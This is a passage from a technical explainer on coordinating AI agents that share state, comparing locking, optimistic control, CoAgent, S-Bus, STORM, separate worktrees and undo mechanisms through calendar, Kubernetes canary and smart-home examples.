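A *read* returns part of the shared state without changing it, and a *write* changes it. After an agent reads the calendar, the result stays in its context as text. If another program then changes the calendar, the agent has a *stale view* until it reads again or is notified of the change. In Case 2, the calendar agent's view became stale when the delivery assistant wrote its entry.

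Suppose both agents prefer 14:30 and would accept 16:00 as their second choice:

| Run | Delivery | Meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery assistant finishes, then calendar agent starts | 14:30 | 16:00 |
| Calendar agent finishes, then delivery assistant starts | 16:00 | 14:30 |
| Both read before either writes | 14:30 | 14:30 |

A concurrent run is *serializable* if its result matches that of running the same programs one after another in some order. The overlapping run matches neither serial run, so it isn't serializable. The order of the reads and writes shows this too. The assistant and the calendar agent each read the slot before the other wrote to it, so in an equivalent serial run each would have to come before the other, which is impossible.

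Either order satisfies serializability, so a run that puts the meeting at 16:00 is correct in this sense even if the user would have preferred 14:30.

Agents are more likely than ordinary programs to act on a stale view because they take so long between reading and writing. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that a tool call finishes in milliseconds, while the model may reason for seconds or minutes. An agent that thinks for one minute between reading and writing leaves a gap for interference 6,000 times as long as a program that takes 10 milliseconds. In their example, one coding agent reads a file and writes new code that calls a function in it, while a second agent renames that function. Both agents complete their tasks, but the program no longer works.

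Such races also occur in released software. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced a *lost update* in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance. In a lost update, two programs start from the same version and the later save erases the earlier one without an error. The double booking differs slightly because both entries survive.

### Two-phase locking

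A *lock* makes other programs wait. Any number of programs can hold a shared lock for reading at the same time, but only one can hold an exclusive lock for writing, and only while nobody else holds a lock of either kind. In *two-phase locking*, a program first acquires locks and then releases them, and it can't acquire a new one after it has started releasing. In the usual version, it keeps all its locks until it finishes. Applied to Case 2, it could go like this:

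1. The delivery assistant takes a shared lock on the afternoon's entries and reads them.
2. The calendar agent does the same.
3. The assistant asks for an exclusive lock so that it can write. It has to wait, because the calendar agent still holds a shared lock.
4. The calendar agent also asks for an exclusive lock and has to wait for the assistant. This is a deadlock.
5. The system detects the deadlock and picks one program to cancel, here the calendar agent. It reverses any changes that agent has made and releases its locks.
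6. The assistant writes the delivery and finishes. The calendar agent starts again, finds 14:30 taken and moves the meeting to 16:00.

Locking each call separately would not help. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) notes that this leaves the planning time unprotected, while locking the whole workflow also delays unrelated tasks.

### Optimistic concurrency control

*Optimistic concurrency control* lets every program proceed and checks for conflicts at the end. Suppose the afternoon's entries are at version 7:

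1. Both agents read version 7, and the system records this.
2. Each agent prepares its change in a private buffer that the other can't see.
3. The assistant finishes first. The system confirms that the entries are still at version 7, publishes the delivery and raises the number to 8.
4. The calendar agent finishes. The system finds version 8 instead of 7, discards the agent's work and makes it start again.

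No program waits, but the one that finishes second loses all its work. This loss is acceptable in databases because a typical transaction takes milliseconds to repeat.

### Why agents strain both methods

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why the classical methods suit agents badly. The first is that a lock that lasts milliseconds in a database lasts minutes when a language model holds it, and restarting an agent discards minutes of paid inference.

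Agents also read much more than they need. A coding agent may search an entire project before changing one line, and a calendar agent may read a whole month to find one free hour. Under locking, no one else could change anything in that month while the agent held the lock. Under optimistic control, a new dentist appointment on the 28th could force the agent to restart its search for a time on the 3rd.

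Many effects can't stay in a private buffer until the agent finishes. For example, an agent that changes a running service often has to see the effect before it can continue. Locking has a similar problem when the system cancels a deadlocked program, because there may be no general way to reverse what that program has already done.

In Khan's tests, locking raised costs to as much as 1.6 times the unprotected level with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An optimistic method measurably increased token use on only one workload, by about 8%. Lyu and colleagues found optimistic control far more expensive on tasks they had designed to collide. The cost probably depends mainly on how often agents conflict and how much work each conflict discards.

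### The canary failure

Lyu and colleagues recorded a race between two agents on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs many services. A faulty update had left three services, including one called geo, on a bad image (the packaged program a service runs). Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a *canary* for geo, a copy that would later receive a small share of real traffic as a trial.

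| Time | Agent A (repair) | Agent B (canary) | State of the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | | | geo and two other services have the bad image |
| before 4.5 s | lists the services and finds three to repair | | unchanged |
| 4.5 s | | reads geo's image | unchanged |
| 6.1 s | | creates a canary with the image it read | the canary has the bad image too |
| 8.2 s | repairs the three services | | geo is repaired, the canary is not |

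Both agents reported success. A's final check listed the new canary, but A judged that it was outside the incident. The canary had no traffic yet, so nothing would have seemed wrong until the next release.

Running the agents one at a time, in either order, would have avoided this outcome. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired image, and if B had gone first, A would have found the canary as a fourth faulty service. Giving each agent its own objects to change would not have prevented the failure, because the errors were in what the agents had read. Their changes were already separate, since A changed only existing services and B only created a new one.

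### An order fixed at launch, with notices and repairs

CoAgent, the system that Lyu and colleagues built, sits between the agents and their tools. Instead of making an agent wait or start over, it tells the agent what has changed and lets it correct its own work:

1. Before the agents start, CoAgent fixes a serial order, such as A before B.
2. When an agent reads, it should see writes by agents earlier in the order but not by later ones. If a later agent has already changed the object, CoAgent supplies a saved copy or a recorded result, or temporarily undoes the change.
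3. Writes take effect immediately.
4. If an earlier agent changes something that a later agent has already read, CoAgent adds a notice to the later agent's context. That agent decides whether the change matters and redoes only the actions that depended on the old value.
5. If two writes to the same object arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent normally undoes the later agent's write, applies the earlier agent's and puts the other back on top. This step doesn't require a model's judgment.

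Notices go only from earlier agents to later ones. To see why, suppose x and y both start at 8, and one agent must set x to half of y while the other must set y to half of x. If each were notified of the other's changes, they would keep halving the numbers forever. With a fixed order, the first agent sets x to 4, the second sets y to 2, and both stop.

In the canary case, A came before B. When A repaired geo, B received a notice, read geo's image again and corrected the canary with a single command. The rest of B's work remained valid. B finished the correction 6.4 seconds after A's repair.

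Undoing a write requires an *inverse*, an action that restores the earlier state. CoAgent requires each tool's maker to provide one in advance, because the write may destroy the information needed to reverse it. A tool therefore has three parts: one saves whatever the inverse will need, one makes the change and one reverses it. For example, a tool that deletes a database first saves a copy of its contents. If a tool has no inverse, as with external e-mail or a payment, CoAgent holds the call until every earlier agent has finished.

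In Case 2, suppose the delivery assistant comes first in the order. Its entry takes effect, and the calendar agent receives a notice that 14:30 is no longer free. If the calendar agent has only drafted the new meeting time, it can choose 16:00 instead. But if the calendar sends new invitations whenever a meeting moves, the move cannot be fully undone, so CoAgent would have to delay it until the delivery assistant had finished.

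### Results on ten conflicting workloads

Lyu and colleagues took five tasks from WorkBench, which simulates office work such as calendars and e-mail, and five from AIOpsLab, which involves repairing live services. They wrote a second task to conflict with each one and ran every pair ten times under each method, using the model DeepSeek v4 flash. A run passed if its result matched that of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

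| Method | Pass rate | Speed compared with serial runs | Token cost compared with serial runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncoordinated | 13% | about 1.5× | about the same |
| Two-phase locking | much higher than uncoordinated | 1.04× | substantially higher |
| Optimistic control | much higher than uncoordinated | 0.93× | 1.83× |
| CoAgent | about 5% below serial | 1.4× | 1.15× |

Locking produced 0.81 deadlocks per run, and optimistic control forced 0.95 restarts per run. Both methods therefore lost nearly all the time that working in parallel should have saved. The canary case shows where the time went:

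| Method | Total time | Canary's image | Work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | good | none |
| Uncoordinated | 31.8 s | bad | none |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | good | all of B's first attempt, after a deadlock at about 16 s |
| Optimistic control | 63.7 s | good | about 32 s of B's work |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | good | none, apart from one corrected setting |

The 13% pass rate doesn't measure how often agents would conflict in ordinary use, because every pair was designed to conflict. The original tasks in both collections are independent of one another. The comparison between methods is more informative, although Lyu and colleagues wrote all the versions they tested, including the locking and optimistic ones.

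CoAgent guarantees serializability only under three assumptions. First, each agent must be able to complete its task when it works alone. Second, every action on shared state must go through a registered tool that correctly declares what it reads and writes, and the agent must take in each notice of a change before acting again. Third, an agent that receives a notice must judge correctly whether the change affects its plan, and redo exactly the right actions.

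The last assumption has no counterpart in a database. It failed in five of the 100 runs, when an agent received a notice but misjudged its relevance. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make fewer such errors. That seems likely, but a lock works regardless of the model's judgment. An occasional calendar error may be acceptable in exchange for speed, but for payments it would make more sense to wait for a lock.

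### S-Bus and STORM

Two systems from May 2026 stay closer to optimistic control but check each write as it happens, so an agent loses one step after a conflict instead of the whole task. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes the first, in which agents fetch and save shared texts through a server. In one example, several agents are fixing a bug in a web framework and all read a description of the database. One agent changes the database named in the description from PostgreSQL to SQLite. When a second agent tries to save a script written for PostgreSQL, the server rejects the save, and the agent has to read the new description before trying again.

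STORM, from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, applies a similar rule to files of program code.

| | S-Bus | STORM |
|---|---|---|
| What it tracks | each agent's requests to the server and the version it received | the version of each file an agent has opened in the shared editor |
| When it rejects a write | the item, or another item the agent has read, has changed | the file, or another file the agent has read, has changed |
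| What the agent receives | an error, after which it reads again and retries | the current file, the differences and a list of outdated files |
| Main measurement | saves based on outdated readings | share of software tests passed |

Khan had four agents plan a data system together, each writing one part and reading the others. With the server's check turned off, 590 of 639 saves relied on an outdated reading, which shows how common outdated readings can be when agents work on closely connected parts. With the check on, none of 638 saves did. That result mainly confirms that the server worked as designed, because it refuses exactly the saves that the test counts.

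A stale view doesn't always spoil the result, though. In another of Khan's tests, each agent again had its own item to write, and the results were coherent in every run, whether or not the agents had current readings.

Liu and colleagues measured the finished work. They gave teams of four agents 16 Python projects with the code removed, and calculated the average share of each project's tests that passed:

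| Model | One agent | Four agents with separate copies | Four agents with STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% |

STORM beat separate copies with all three models but beat a single agent only with Claude. When the researchers counted all tests together, which gives large projects more weight, STORM had the best results with every model. On one project, chardet, a single Claude agent passed 99.7% of the tests and the STORM team passed 22.1%.

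Version checks also account for only part of STORM's advantage. Its agents leave short comments in the code explaining what each change is for. Without these comments, the Claude score fell from 82.5% to 70.9%, and the lead over separate copies shrank from 18.7 points to 7.1. Agents apparently benefit from knowing why other agents made their changes, as well as from having current files. The calendar agent would similarly benefit from knowing why a delivery was on Wednesday.

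### What the exhaustive model check of S-Bus covers

Khan described the S-Bus algorithm in a formal language and had a model checker search every state that three agents could reach within fixed limits. The checker examined 20,763,484 states and found no case in which the server accepted a save after another item in the agent's log had changed. A smaller search with four agents also found none. A separate computer-checked proof, which assumes one basic axiom, extends the central result to any number of agents.

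These results cover the algorithm but not the program that implements it, which Khan checked with ordinary tests. They also do not cover whether the agents' texts agree. Two agents can each work from current information and still write contradictory plans.

The largest omission is *hidden reads*, in which an agent relies on something already in its conversation without requesting it again. In Khan's main test, 73.9% of the items an agent used in a step were ones it had not requested from the server in that step. S-Bus reduces the problem by keeping its log for the whole session, but Khan estimates that it still covers less than 70% of genuine reads.

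The check also doesn't cover items that don't exist yet when an agent searches. In Case 2, if a calendar app gave every entry its own version number, each agent would create a new entry without changing one that the other had read, so S-Bus would accept both. To detect the double booking, the app would have to assign a version to the whole afternoon, including its free time. The canary failure is similar, since A's list was out of date only because B had created something new.

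### Separate workspaces merged at the end

Another way to keep agents from interfering is to give each one its own copy of the files. Programmers commonly do this with a git *worktree*, a separate folder with its own branch. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) describes a system in which a manager agent merges the branches, and an agent that submits a conflicting change has to resolve the conflict.

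Yang and colleagues cite figures in which this system scored 63.3% with separate workspaces and 55.5% without them, while a single agent scored 57.2%. Taken with the STORM results, these figures suggest that separate copies are better than a shared folder with no control, and that a shared folder with version checks may be better still. Which approach works best depends largely on how the work divides. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, on reproducing a research paper, separate copies scored 98.2 and STORM scored 72.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that separate copies cause no loss when each task fits into its own files.

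Merging detects conflicts late, and an ordinary merge checks only for overlapping text. If the two agents in Case 2 each had their own copy of the calendar, each would add an entry at 14:30. The merge would treat these as separate additions and keep both, producing the double booking again.

Much of what agents change can't be copied. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) warns that worktrees separate code but not databases or external services, which the agents still share. A phone could make a draft copy of the calendar, but it has only one ringer, and the courier company won't keep a separate version of its bookings for each agent.

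### When an action has no inverse

Some actions can't be reversed but can be *compensated*, meaning a second action makes up for the first. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a paper on agents that operate app screens, gives the example of sending a cancellation message after a mistaken notification. Its design also marks effects that the system can't reverse, so users don't mistake a partial undo for a complete one.

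*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three requirements for an exact undo: a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent has the authority to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The researchers classified 536 tools that agents can call, and labeled 115 (57%) of the 203 that change something as irreversible. These labels are drafts. They matched only 75 of 148 ratings in a review by one of the two researchers, who mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed. Where the two differed, the review usually rated the tool as less reversible.

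Undoing a change can also erase someone else's work. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file after someone else had edited it, that person's edits disappeared. Merging the versions preserved changes in separate paragraphs, but overlapping changes still needed a decision. For a calendar, deleting the one entry an agent added would be safer than restoring yesterday's copy.

Atomix, a system by Mohammadi and colleagues, delays actions that cannot be undone. For example, when an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then e-mails a confirmation, Atomix makes the bookings immediately because it can cancel them, though perhaps for a fee. It holds the e-mail and reports to the agent that it is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the e-mail. In a test with 1,000 messages, it sent all 500 that should have gone out and none of the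 500 that should not.

Delay works for a confirmation at the end of a task, but not for a question whose answer the agent needs before it can continue. Few systems offer any form of undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found some form of undo in only 27 of them, and methods for reversing outside effects were even rarer.

### When makers do not share a protocol

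CoAgent and Atomix protect shared state only if every agent uses their tools. Atomix also depends on correct descriptions of what each tool affects. Agents wait unnecessarily if a description is too broad, and the system misses conflicts if it is too narrow. Agents can also bypass STORM's shared editor by changing a file with a system command. STORM notices the change afterward but can't prevent it.

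CoAgent can create missing tools on request, using a second agent that can inspect the system but not change it. Over 71 repair tasks, this second agent built 25 tools. Twelve of them make changes, and each of those 12 has a working inverse. Agents with these tools completed 63 of the tasks, while agents using ordinary commands completed 45. But the tools help only if the agents' makers are willing to route the agents' actions through CoAgent.

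On a phone, it would be more practical to put the check in the calendar app, since every agent has to go through the app to change an entry. Web servers have been able to run this kind of check since 1999. The server attaches a version label to each page, and a program can send the label back when it tries to change the page. If the page has changed in the meantime, the server refuses the new change. A calendar app could require a current label with every write and return an error without one, even to agents whose makers had never heard of the scheme.

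This method works even though Android 17 hides from the app which agent is calling. An agent that has seen the delivery can still deliberately book a meeting at the same time. The app would have to choose how much each label covers. One label for the whole calendar would cause many needless refusals, and one for each entry would miss accidental double-booking, so one for each day might be a reasonable compromise.

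The calendar app can protect only its own data. If the delivery assistant books the courier first and the calendar then rejects the entry, the booking still stands. The assistant could reduce this risk by adding the slot to the calendar before it contacts the courier, because a calendar entry is easier to undo than a courier booking.

### Home routines and the limit of a serial order

Researchers applied these guarantees to homes before language-model agents became common. *Home, SafeHome* (Ahsan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) considers routines, which are fixed sequences of commands. In one example, a Monday-night routine opens the garage, sends a robotic trash can to the driveway and closes the garage. If the user starts a bedtime routine at the same moment, it may close the garage while the trash can is still on its way out. Running the routines one after the other, in either order, avoids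 this.

In SafeHome, a routine had to obtain locks for all its devices before it started, but it could lend a lock to another routine while it didn't need the device. This was possible because each routine listed its devices in advance, which an agent usually can't do. Ahsan and colleagues rejected optimistic control because residents would see lights and appliances switch back whenever a routine had to restart. If a device failed partway through a routine, SafeHome reversed the earlier commands where it could, but while it could turn off a sprinkler, for example, it couldn't recover the water already used.

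The most relaxed version of SafeHome let routines overlap as long as the final state was one that running them one at a time, in some order, could have produced. In tests based on real homes and a simulated factory, its delays were at most 23.1% longer than with no coordination.

Ahsan and colleagues also ran two routines on real devices, one that turned all the lights on and one that turned them all off. Without coordination, some lights could end up on and others off. SafeHome would prevent this mixture, but it would treat "all on" and "all off" as equally correct because it has no information about whether anyone needs the light.

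The same limit applies to Case 1. The two programs change Do Not Disturb twenty minutes apart, so the run is already serial and there is no race to prevent, but the later change still overrides the earlier one. Lyu and colleagues exclude such cases from CoAgent's guarantee by requiring that every serial order leave each agent able to do its task. If an order doesn't, they call the failure "one of specification, not of concurrency".

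Keeping every program's contribution can make contradictions more common. When Khan had several agents write to the same text, the result contradicted itself in every run with S-Bus, compared with 85.6% of runs where the last save replaced the others. The check had preserved each agent's contribution, including any incompatible parts.

The focus automation could instead hold a lock on Do Not Disturb for the whole meeting. The assistant would then have to wait until 15:00, forty minutes after the courier was due. The program that started first would get priority, though the user might well have ranked them differently.
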